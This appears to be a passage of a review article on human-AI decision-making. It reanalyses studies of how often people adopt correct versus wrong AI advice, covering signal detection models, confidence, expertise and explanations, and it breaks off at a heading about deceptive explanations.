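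In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked for the point at which people should stop overruling an AI. They showed 1,501 Americans statements drawn from Wikipedia, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true, and asked them to judge whether each was true. Participants, unlike the model, could search the web. They didn't answer before seeing the estimate, so the experiment can't be used to count changed answers, but it does show when people made better decisions than the model.

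Participants were right 73.5% of the time and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had always followed the model. But when the model put the probability of truth above 69% or below 33%, they did worse than they would have done by following it. When it put the probability at 50%, they were right 62% of the time. In a second experiment, the model decided the cases it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing its assessment. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people made every decision with the model's assessment in view.

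In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model that could search the web. On its own, the model was right on 86.4% of the statements. They predict that people who see its assessments will be right 83.0% of the time, and that the best division of labour between people and the model will reach 86.7%, with people deciding about one statement in seven. The 86.4% was measured, but both predictions assume that people would react to the new model's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so these figures probably understate the model's lead.

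### Ten datasets together

The melanoma and Barrett's experiments had 12 and 22 participants, too few to establish how well people in general judge advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths in the bowel, spotting faked videos and false headlines, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AIs were right 77% of the time on average.

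People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. Only the AI was right in 21% of all cases, and only the person in 13%. In these conflicts, people usually kept their own answer, but they switched to the AI's more often when it was right (34% of the time) than when it was wrong (20%).

With these numbers, the overall switch rate is 29%, and the gain splits as follows:

(0.29 × 0.08) + (2 × 0.21 × 0.13 × 0.14 / 0.34) = 0.023 + 0.022

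Discrimination therefore accounts for about half of the pooled gain of 4.5 points, a far larger share than among the dermatologists or the endoscopists. This counts against the strong form of the view, that the whole benefit comes from the AI being more accurate. The share is larger partly because the gap between uptake of correct and wrong advice is twice as wide, at 14 points, and partly because the AI was only 8 points more accurate than the people, so blind switching would have gained them less.

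The 14-point figure needs some caution, because in four of the ten datasets no one answered the same case both with and without the AI. For these, Berger and colleagues infer uptake by comparing two groups. If 40 of 100 unaided people disagree with the AI on a case, and 30 of 100 people with its advice do, they infer that a quarter of those who could have switched did so. They average these rates over cases, counting a rate as zero if it is negative or if every unaided person already agreed with the AI.

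Both rules distort the average, in opposite directions. If nobody disagreed with the AI, nobody had a chance to switch, so counting this as zero uptake makes people look more stubborn than they are. Turning negative rates into zeros makes them look less stubborn, because it keeps chance differences that look like switching toward the AI's answer and discards those that look like switching away from it. In one dataset, about five people in each group judged each hotel review. With five people per group, if the advice had no effect and half of the unaided people disagreed with the AI, this method would still report an average uptake of about 19%. It is unclear whether the two distortions together widen or narrow the gap in uptake between correct and wrong advice.

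The headline dataset has a different problem, because the analysis counts "unsure" as a wrong answer and ChatGPT was often unsure whether a true headline was true. A person who kept believing such a headline was counted as resisting bad advice, though ChatGPT had hardly contradicted them. This probably overstates how well people can tell when the AI is right.

The other six datasets do record a first answer from the same person, so uptake there is a direct count. But some of the apparent discrimination may not come from judging the advice. People sometimes correct a slip when they look at a case again, and if they are more likely to reverse a slip than a sound answer, r will exceed w even if they ignore the AI. The bowel specialists, for instance, judged each video a second time at least two weeks after the first. The pooled gap shows that people make more good changes than bad ones for reasons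 beyond the AI's accuracy, but it may overstate how well they recognise good advice.

### A signal detection model

When people rarely adopt correct advice, they may be unable to recognise it, or they may recognise it but be reluctant to change their answer. Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate these two explanations. Their model assumes that each piece of conflicting advice gives the person an impression of how likely it is to be right. Correct advice gives a stronger impression on average, but some incorrect advice seems more convincing than some correct advice. The person switches when the impression passes a threshold.

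Two numbers describe such a person. The discrimination ability, d′, is the distance between the average impression from correct advice and the average impression from wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. The response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the person needs a strong impression before switching, and a negative c that they switch readily. The formulas are

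d′ = z(r) − z(w)

c = −½ [z(r) + z(w)]

where z turns a rate into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1. For the pooled rates, z(0.34) is −0.41 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives

d′ = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

c = −½ (−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63

A d′ of 0.43 is low. Someone with that ability who saw one correct and one wrong piece of advice side by side would pick the correct one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The c of 0.63 shows that people were clearly reluctant to switch. The table compares these values with those from three single experiments. One of these is the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, which is separate from the hotel reviews in the pool.

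| Data | Uptake of correct advice (r) | Uptake of wrong advice (w) | Discrimination (points) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 14 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Maron and colleagues, melanoma | 46% | 39% | 7 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Roser and colleagues, Barrett's | 36% | 29% | 7 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, hotel reviews | 30% | 28% | 2 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

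People followed correct advice more often than wrong advice in every row, but the difference was 7 points or less in the single experiments. "People can barely tell" would describe these results better than "people cannot tell". The dermatologists gained nearly twice as much as the people in the pooled data, although their d′ was less than half as large. Their program was 17 points more accurate than they were, and they were more willing to switch.

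A person's threshold is easier to change than their discrimination, since it is enough to tell them to switch more often. The model gives the threshold that brings the largest gain for a given d′:

best c = ln(W / R) / d′

With W = 0.13, R = 0.21 and d′ = 0.43, the best threshold c is about −1.1. A person using it would accept 91% of the correct advice and 82% of the wrong advice, and would gain 8.5 points instead of 4.5. Copying the AI every time would gain 8.0 points, so at this level of discrimination a person's judgement about the advice can add at most half a point. With a d′ of 2 and the best threshold for that value, the gain would be about 16 points.

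How to raise a low gain therefore depends on the task. In the pool's hotel-review dataset, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, which is close to guessing. Berger and colleagues point out that these people would have done much better just by taking more advice. In the book-review task, people had to say whether the writer liked the book. They were right 88% of the time alone, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Taking more advice indiscriminately would have made them less accurate, so they could have improved much only by getting better at telling when the AI was right.

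### A cue on the screen

The dermatologists had some basis for telling the program's good advice from its bad, so doing it poorly may have been partly their own fault. The program displayed its confidence next to each verdict. Its confidence averaged 65% in the conflicts where it was right and 33% in those where the dermatologist was right.

Participants made limited use of the program's confidence, which averaged 63% when they switched to its answer and 54% when they kept their own. If they had relied on it more, they would probably have corrected more errors and abandoned fewer correct answers, but they may not have known how informative it was. Maron and colleagues had told them the program's overall accuracy, which helps people decide how often to switch but not in which cases.

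*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) develops the same point in theory, using a signal detection model that varies an AI's accuracy separately from how well its confidence tracks whether it is right. In some settings, people make better decisions with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one, because the less accurate AI's confidence is a better guide to its errors. This assumes that people act on the confidence they see, which the dermatologists did only weakly.

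### How often people follow and how well they choose

Final accuracy alone can't show whether people have become better at judging advice. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with an AI that is right 70% of the time. One group follows only 30% of the AI's recommendations, all of them correct, and overrides the rest. Another follows 90% and overrides the other 10%, all of which are correct. Both groups are right 60% of the time, although the first made the best possible choice of which 30% to follow and the second made the worst possible choice of which 90% to follow.

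A real experiment can produce a milder version of this confusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice increased the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations had a similar effect on how often people followed the AI whether it was right or wrong. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them. The improvement can't be attributed to people getting better at telling right advice from wrong, because people who follow a mostly accurate AI more often will improve anyway.

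Guo and colleagues, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to measure the cost of each fault. They compare the person with three imaginary decision-makers:

- One always uses the same source, the person's own answers or the AI's, whichever is more accurate overall.
- One makes the best possible choice in every conflict, given the available information.
- One also chooses as well as possible, but has to switch exactly as often as the real person did.

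The reliance loss is the second decision-maker's score minus the third's, and it measures how much the person loses by switching too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the third decision-maker's score minus the person's own, and it measures how much the person loses by switching on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the second and first decision-makers' scores, which is the most that combining the two sources could add.

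They applied this to an experiment in which Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from the US law school admission test, with help from an AI chosen to be about as accurate as the participants. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, an interface that only discourages people from trusting the AI would barely improve their scores.

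Guo and colleagues also looked again at an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, the source of the hotel-review data in Berger and colleagues' pool. In that experiment, always following the AI would have done better than people did in nearly every condition, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting people's answers. Because the participants had almost nothing to add to the AI, an experiment like this can't reveal much about whether people add anything.

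The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker is assumed to know. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let it learn from the same data they used to score it, which comes close to letting it know in advance which answer is right. No real person could know that, so the result overstates what better judgement could achieve. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

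Which fault we imagine fixing first also matters. The next table applies several policies to the pooled conflicts. The AI alone was right in 21% of these conflicts, and the person alone was right in 13%.

| How the person handles conflicts | Gain over answering alone (points) |
|---|---|
| As people actually did | 4.5 |
| Copies the AI every time | 8.0 |
| Discriminates no better, but uses the best threshold | 8.5 |
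| Switches no more often, but only when the AI is right | 9.7 |
| Resolves every conflict correctly | 21.0 |

If people switched as often as they do now but always chose the right cases, they would gain about 5 points, and switching more often would then add the other 11. Guo and colleagues' method follows this order, which, with perfect foresight, makes reluctance to switch look like the bigger problem. In the reverse order, adjusting the threshold for switching adds 4 points, and better discrimination between right and wrong AI answers has to supply the remaining 12 or 13. Neither change achieves much alone, because better discrimination is of little use to people who rarely switch, and a better threshold does little for people who can't tell when the AI is right.

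### A second person who has not seen the advice

Berger and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by not asking anyone to judge the AI's advice. A person and the AI each answer independently, and if they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing what the AI said, and on a two-option question that answer decides the result. The researchers simulated this method by combining answers that unaided people had already given. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 points overall. It requires a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

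The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the conflicts in which it was right and 53% of those in which it was wrong. This 18-point gap is only slightly wider than the 14-point gap for people who saw the advice. Most of the improvement therefore comes from siding with the AI more often, which helps because the AI was usually more accurate. Based on these rounded rates, the arrangement gains about 8 points over a person alone, the same as copying the AI would.

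When the AI was wrong, the second-opinion arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice. People who had a correct answer of their own kept it 80% of the time after seeing the wrong advice, whereas the second person's opinion preserved it only 47% of the time. An independent second opinion is least reliable in the cases where it is most needed, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too.

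## Do confidence and expertise predict the right changes?

People who can't tell whether an AI's answer is right may still have some idea whether their own is. If they are surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones, they can do better by keeping the answers they feel sure of and giving up the rest. This would ease worries about both stubbornness and gullibility. Expertise might help in the same way if experience teaches people which of their judgements to trust.

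### Confident people switch less

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. In the 206 conflict cases, they switched 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% of the time when it was 5. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching by 42%. (The odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching, so they fell from about 4.5 to 0.56 over the whole scale.)

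The students' confidence averaged 3.66, which was higher than their accuracy justified, since only 37.0% of their first answers were right. The published percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of the conflicts and wrong in 98, and that the students adopted 70 of the 108 correct answers, or 65%. If the 37.0% covers the same 206 cases, as the totals suggest, the students started with about 76 correct answers and kept at most 33 of them after seeing the AI's, a loss of at least 57%. On these figures, they were at most about 8 points more likely to adopt a correct AI answer than to give up a correct answer of their own, even though confidence strongly affected whether they switched. Cohen and colleagues ran the confidence analysis after the fact and call it exploratory. They warn that resisting advice is useful only when the advice is wrong.

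A simple model shows how confidence can matter so much and help so little. Suppose people are either sure or unsure of a first answer, and nothing else affects whether they switch. They switch at the rate s when unsure and t when sure. They are sure of a share p of their correct answers and a share q of their wrong ones. Their uptake of correct advice is then s(1 − q) + tq, their uptake of wrong advice is s(1 − p) + tp, and subtracting one from the other gives

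discrimination = (s − t) × (p − q)

Holding on to confident answers achieves little unless people are confident much more often when they are right than when they are wrong. With s = 0.82 and t = 0.36, roughly the extremes among the students, someone who is sure of 60% of their correct answers and 55% of their wrong ones has a discrimination of 0.46 × 0.05, or about 2 points. If they were sure of 80% of their correct answers and 30% of their wrong ones, it would be 23 points.

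### Are people surer when they are right?

The dermatologists in the melanoma experiment were slightly more confident when they were right. Across all images, Maron and colleagues report an average confidence of 67.3% in correct first answers and 60.8% in wrong ones. In cases where the program disagreed with them, the averages were 63.2% and 60.8%. The gap is probably smaller there because those cases exclude many easy images, which dermatologists classify confidently and correctly and the program classifies the same way.

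In the same conflicts, the program's confidence was a far better sign of a right answer than the dermatologists' confidence was. It averaged about twice as high when the program was right as when it was wrong. The two confidence scales aren't strictly comparable, but the margins of error for the program's two averages were far apart, while those for the dermatologists' averages overlapped almost completely. The program's disagreement also lowered the dermatologists' confidence by about 15 points between their first and final answers, whether they had started out right or wrong.

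In the Barrett's trial, endoscopists had low confidence before both good and bad changes. Roser and colleagues report that the endoscopists' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 9, averaged 3.44 for the errors they later corrected and 2.80 for the correct diagnoses they later abandoned. These averages leave out the answers they kept, so higher confidence may still have helped them keep some correct ones. Their confidence also rose after both kinds of change, by 0.79 points after a correction and 0.97 after a change to a wrong diagnosis, but there were only 31 changes to a wrong diagnosis, so the 0.97-point rise could be due to chance.

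Self-confidence does predict performance to some extent in other settings. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that people who were more confident in themselves before a task also did better on it, and that AI advice did not weaken this relationship. Their confidence in the AI was unrelated to how well they did. The study measured performance on whole tasks, so it doesn't show that people were more confident when they were right and the AI disagreed than when they were wrong.

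The most encouraging result comes from a task that nearly everyone is good at, recognizing everyday things such as bears and bicycles. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to identify such things in distorted pictures. Participants saw an AI's classification beside three quarters of the pictures and learned the right answer after every picture. Their accuracy with the AI was close to what they would have achieved by choosing the right answer every time either they or the AI would have reached it alone. When their confidence was low, they did much better than they would have by copying the AI.

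Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people know how well they recognise everyday objects, but are less aware of how well they judge moles or strangers' incomes. But participants saw the AI's answer from the start and rated their confidence only when they gave their own answer. They may therefore have given some of the low ratings because the AI disagreed with them, and the experiment can't show whether confidence in an independent first answer would have been as useful.

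### Correcting people's confidence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to improve people's use of advice by improving their confidence. They began with 94 people who each predicted whether 20 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year, and they measured how far each person's confidence departed from their accuracy. This measure, the expected calibration error, sorts a person's predictions into groups by confidence:

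calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

N is the number of predictions and nₘ is the number in group m. If a group's average confidence is 80% and 60% of its predictions are right, it contributes a gap of 20 points, weighted by the group's size.

People with larger calibration errors were more often wrong at the end, both when the AI was right (a rank correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34). Some of this is unsurprising, because someone who is bad at the task but as confident as everybody else will have a large calibration error and will also make more mistakes, including ones unrelated to the AI. Ma and colleagues also found that when people's answers conflicted with the AI's, they ended up wrong more often if they had been confident in a wrong answer or doubtful about a right one. This confirms that people act on their confidence, but it doesn't show how often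 their confidence is misplaced.

In a later experiment, people got help matching their confidence to their accuracy before using the AI. They performed better and missed less of the AI's correct advice, but they were wrong just as often when the AI was wrong. Better-matched confidence seems to have helped people give up wrong answers but not keep correct ones.

### Seniority in the clinic

When an AI disagrees with them, senior doctors usually keep their own answer more often than junior doctors do. They also disagree with the AI less often, and the two patterns are easy to confuse. In the ear study, Yi and colleagues report that professors switched in 65.8% of conflicts, senior residents in 84.0% and junior residents in 79.7%. Their counts give only an estimated range for how often each group followed correct and wrong advice, because the paper doesn't report in how many conflicts both the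 doctor and the AI were wrong.

| Group | Accuracy alone | Conflicts, as a share of all cases | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 professors | 78.7% | 25% | 76–79% | 13–15% | 89.7% |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 37% | 90–94% | 20–26% | 93.8% |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 47% | 82–85% | 36–53% | 86.6% |

The professors were the hardest to mislead, but they also turned down the most good advice. The gap between how often doctors followed good advice and how often they followed wrong advice was at least as wide for the senior residents as for the professors, and clearly narrower for the junior residents. Some training seems to have helped doctors recognise the AI's errors, but there was no sign that a professor's extra experience helped further. However, all of the wrong advice was about the same five images, and the professors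 followed it only twice.

The professors began nearly 14 points ahead of the senior residents and finished 4 points behind, partly because they rejected 13 to 15 correct diagnoses from the AI. They also changed 15 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. The AI had agreed with at least 11 of those correct diagnoses, so the changes are more likely to reflect inconsistency between sessions three months apart than bad advice.

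In the brain MRI study, Wang and colleagues found that junior radiologists changed 30.0% of their conclusions and senior radiologists 21.2%. These are shares of all cases, so the juniors may have changed more conclusions because more of their initial ones were wrong, and not necessarily because they were more willing to switch. In the ear study, junior residents switched in 38% of all cases and professors in 17%, mainly because the residents disagreed with the AI nearly twice as often to begin with.

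The clearest claim that expertise can do harm comes from the Barrett's trial. Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI was right. They suggest that experts were reluctant to trust the AI. The finding is based on very small counts.

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake of correct advice | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
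| Uptake of wrong advice | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Correct answers dropped although the AI agreed | 6 of 457 (1.3%) | 5 of 183 (2.7%) |

The claim concerns the bottom row, with five cases against six. On a yes-or-no question, an AI that is right agrees with a correct first answer, so in these cases the experts abandoned a diagnosis that the AI had just confirmed. Distrust is one explanation, but people also change their minds when they watch a video again. The top two rows are more relevant to conflicts, and there the experts showed no discrimination at all. With only 18 cases of wrong advice, though, two more switches would have raised their uptake from 28% to 39%. (The paper describes 4 experts and 18 non-experts, but the counts fit 6 and 16 people who each judged 47 videos, so some of the "experts" may be misclassified.)

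### Tutors, call centres and the best performers

Job experience doesn't always make people better at an experiment's task. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student met the standards for effective praise. Without help, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the laypeople 71.4%. An AI that was right 80% of the time then raised the tutors' accuracy by about 2 percentage points and the laypeople's by about 4.

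Chen and colleagues conclude that novices rely on AI too much and experts too little. They report that when the AI was wrong, tutors were wrong on 66.0% of cases and lay participants on 74.4%. When the AI was right, tutors were wrong on 19.5% of cases and lay participants on 13.1%. These averages include trials without AI advice, so they understate the effect of the advice. The next table separates the trials with advice from those without.

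| Share of answers that were wrong | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, with AI | Lay people, no AI | Lay people, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI was right | 25.1% | 18.1% | 22.3% | 10.8% |
| Cases where the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 79.6% |

Participants gave no initial answer, but these figures give a rough estimate of how often advice changed people's answers, assuming it never moved anyone away from the answer it recommended. Correct advice corrected about 28% of the tutors' errors (7.0/25.1) and 52% of the lay participants'. Wrong advice led people to replace about 37% of the tutors' correct answers and 56% of the lay participants'. Neither group followed correct advice more often than wrong advice. The tutors were less willing to follow either, which made them less accurate than they could have been because the AI was usually right. They were also 17 years younger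 on average, so training may not explain why they were less willing.

The pattern was similar in a real workplace. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, in which customer service agents could use replies suggested by an AI. The best-performing fifth of agents used the AI at a rate of 18.3%, compared with 39.3% for the worst-performing fifth. Agents at every level were about equally selective about which suggestions they used, so there was no evidence that the best agents were better at spotting the AI's errors. The experiment didn't record what agents would have written without the suggestions.

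Berger and colleagues could compare skill levels more directly in five of their ten datasets, because the same people judged the same cases with and without advice. They divided these people into thirds by accuracy without the AI and estimated each group's discrimination and reluctance to switch. Neither differed systematically between high and low performers.

Low performers were no less reluctant to switch than high performers, but they should switch more often, because the AI is right in more of their conflicts with it. They also gained the most when a second person settled the conflicts instead. That method beat showing them the advice by 8 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for high performers. Part of their gain comes from the second person usually being better at the task.

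### People who overrate themselves

People who are bad at a task tend to overestimate their performance because they lack the skill to notice their mistakes. This is called the Dunning-Kruger effect, and it might make weaker performers switch answers too rarely. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) looked for the effect among 249 people, who answered six logical reasoning questions before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right on four of them. At the end, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

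| Estimate of own score | Switch rate | Uptake of correct advice | Uptake of wrong advice (1 − RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 65% | 33% |
| Accurate | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Too high | 32% | 27% | 73% |

He et al. conclude that people who overrate themselves rely too little on AI. The bottom row is odd, however, because these people seem to have rejected most of the correct advice and accepted most of the wrong advice, which is far worse than deciding by coin toss.

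The likely explanation is that the study grouped people by comparing their estimated score with their final score on the same six questions. If everyone believed they got four right, those who got two would count as overrating themselves and those who got six as underrating themselves, although they all had the same opinion of their ability. People who happened to handle the AI's advice badly would score low and so tend to end up in the bottom row. The low switch rate in that row may have the same explanation, because people who switch less score lower when the AI is mostly correct.

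Some participants then took a tutorial that showed them their mistakes on four more questions, and afterwards answered another six. Uptake of correct advice rose from 24% to 36% among those who had overrated themselves, and fell from 68% to 45% among those who had underrated themselves. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial gave the second group an exaggerated sense of their own ability. But people picked out for an unusually low or high score tend to score closer to the average the next time, with or without a tutorial. When the researchers compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. Overconfidence may well make people ignore good advice, but showing this would require measuring self-assessment and reliance on separate sets of questions.

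### Uptake at each level of confidence

To find out whether confidence leads to the right changes, researchers would need to record it before people see the advice, then report how often people adopt correct and wrong advice at each confidence level. If people act only on how sure they feel, the two rates will be equal at each level, and people will adopt correct advice more often overall only because they are surer when their own answers are right. If they also judge the advice itself, they will adopt correct advice more often than wrong advice even at the same confidence level. Training people to assess their own answers would help in the first case, while in the second it would also be worth giving them better information about the AI's answers.

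Tsuchiya and Baba already have suitable data from their experiment with panels of AIs. Their 348 participants rated their confidence in every first answer on a seven-point scale, for a total of 17,400 ratings. The published agreement and switch rates imply that people disagreed with the AI or the panel's majority in about 30% of cases, which is roughly 5,000 conflicts. One participant wrote, "When I was confident, I didn't change my answer regardless of the AIs." The paper gives only the average confidence of each group, so readers can't tell how often that participant, or anyone else, was right to be confident.

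## Do explanations, conversation and feedback improve the changes?

People might make better changes if the AI explained its answer or discussed it with them, or if they found out afterwards whether it was right. Explanations might help people check the AI's reasons, so that they accept correct advice more often and wrong advice less often. But an explanation can also make any answer more convincing, right or wrong. People would then accept correct and wrong advice more often by about the same amount, so they would switch more without choosing any better.

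If the AI is usually right, explanations can raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow it. The cases in which it is wrong better show whether explanations help people judge its answers. In a law school admission experiment by Gagan Bansal's team, reanalysed in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, explanations improved people's performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong, as we would expect if they were merely persuasive.

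### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, 100 people saw only the AI's verdict, "fake" or "genuine". The other 99 also saw the words that had influenced the verdict most, highlighted to show which verdict each word supported and how strongly. The AI was right on 86% of reviews in general, but it got 8 right and 8 wrong of the 16 the researchers picked for the experiment. They didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

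| Group | Uptake of correct advice | Uptake of wrong advice | Discrimination (points) | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 | 53.9% | 56.3% |

In the first row, people kept 71.9% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them and 70.4% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues conclude from the 71.9% that people could recognise wrong advice, but rejecting right and wrong advice at nearly the same rate doesn't require that ability.

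The highlighted words may have helped, but the evidence is weak. Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlights can't simply have made people switch more, because people would then also have given up significantly more correct answers. Uptake of wrong advice rose by only 2.4 points, but each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the true rise could be as large as the 9-point rise in uptake of correct advice. Discrimination improved by about 7 points, with a standard error of about 6 if the four rates vary independently.

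Accuracy fell slightly in the group without highlights, as expected when people switch almost blindly to an AI that is right less often than they are. It rose by 2.5 points in the group with highlights. These two changes differed significantly, although the groups' final accuracies did not.

Readers probably can't check a highlighted word, because the highlight shows that the program responded to the word but not why the word suggests a fake. Schemmer and colleagues propose that people use the highlights more to learn about the task than to judge the AI. That would fit the results, because people who learn the AI's patterns will also learn its mistakes.

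### Visual puzzles and law school questions

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an answer from the effect of its explanation by showing them one after the other. In the visual-puzzle experiment, students first responded to the AI's answer. They then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had affected the AI's output, and could change their answer again.

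After reading the explanation, students were more confident but no more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, out of 5, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation. In conflicts where the AI was right, correct answers fell from 70 to 67 out of 108 after the explanation. Where the AI was wrong, they stayed at 33 out of 98. Students read the explanation after deciding how to respond to the AI's answer, so this order may have hidden some of the explanation's effect.

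In two further experiments, students saw the AI's answer and explanation together and gave only one answer of their own, so there were no changes to count. The experiments measured how often students agreed with the AI when it was right and how often they chose the correct answer when it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues call the second rate error recovery. The AI was right on six of ten questions in each experiment.

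On the visual puzzles, students who read a language model's explanation agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students who instead saw the AI's probability for each option agreed with 75.8% of the correct answers and recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones. With 20 students in each group, neither difference was statistically significant. The results were quite different for logic questions from the US law school admission test.

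| What students saw besides the AI's answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Recovery when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Persuasion alone can't produce the bottom row. If the language model's explanations had only made its answers more convincing, students would have recovered from fewer of its errors, but they recovered from more. They also scored above the 60% they would have got by copying the AI. This is the best result for explanations in any of these studies, though it rests on four questions that the AI got wrong and 20 students per group. (The paper also gives an identical test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying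 error.)

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written argument. A student can compare each step with the text of the question and notice where the reasoning goes wrong. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the student first has to turn the words back into shapes and positions. The explanation may also have helped students understand a law school question, even if it then argued for the wrong option. Some participants in the medical exam experiment seem to have used a wrong analysis this way.

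The two tasks differed in other ways, so the experiments can't show that the match between words and task was the cause. ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the law school questions, while an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote those for the puzzles, and its explanations may have been worse. It had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to add the counts to its instructions.

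For the puzzles, the AI often spread its probability over several options, which could warn students that it was unsure. For the law school questions, it often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so a student who relied on that figure would have had no warning.

### Prices of used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues tested whether people use advice better when they can see its components. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars' asking prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car and was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and the other on details such as mileage and age. The researchers expected people to be more careful when these conflicted.

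Conflict between the two verdicts made no difference to what people did. When the verdicts agreed, people followed the overall advice more, whether it was right or wrong.

| Cars on which the two verdicts | Correct advice followed, verdicts hidden | Correct advice followed, verdicts shown | Wrong advice followed, verdicts hidden | Wrong advice followed, verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
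| Conflicted | 68.8% | 69.4% | 53.8% | 53.3% |

The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them in both rows, so agreement did not indicate a correct answer. Participants could not have known this. Outside the experiment, agreement between two kinds of evidence often does suggest that an answer is correct, although here both verdicts came from the same model.

Participants who saw both the separate verdicts and written explanations followed 77.4% of the correct advice, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. They also followed more of the wrong advice, 64.6% compared with 56.2%. The gap between the rates for correct and wrong advice was similar in the two groups, at 12.8 and 11.6 points. Participants didn't answer before seeing the advice, so some of their agreement with it would have occurred anyway, but that should be about equally true of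 all the groups.

Mishra and colleagues think the extra information didn't help people find errors because it described how the AI had reached its verdict and added no new evidence about the car. If so, information that people can check independently may help more. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that, in a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations increased people's reliance on language models' answers, while links to sources helped them reject more of the wrong ones. Both also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

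*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern in how people described their own decisions. Those who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. This is a correlation, and it may arise because people who already distrust an AI have more reason to look at the evidence.

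### Explanations written to deceive

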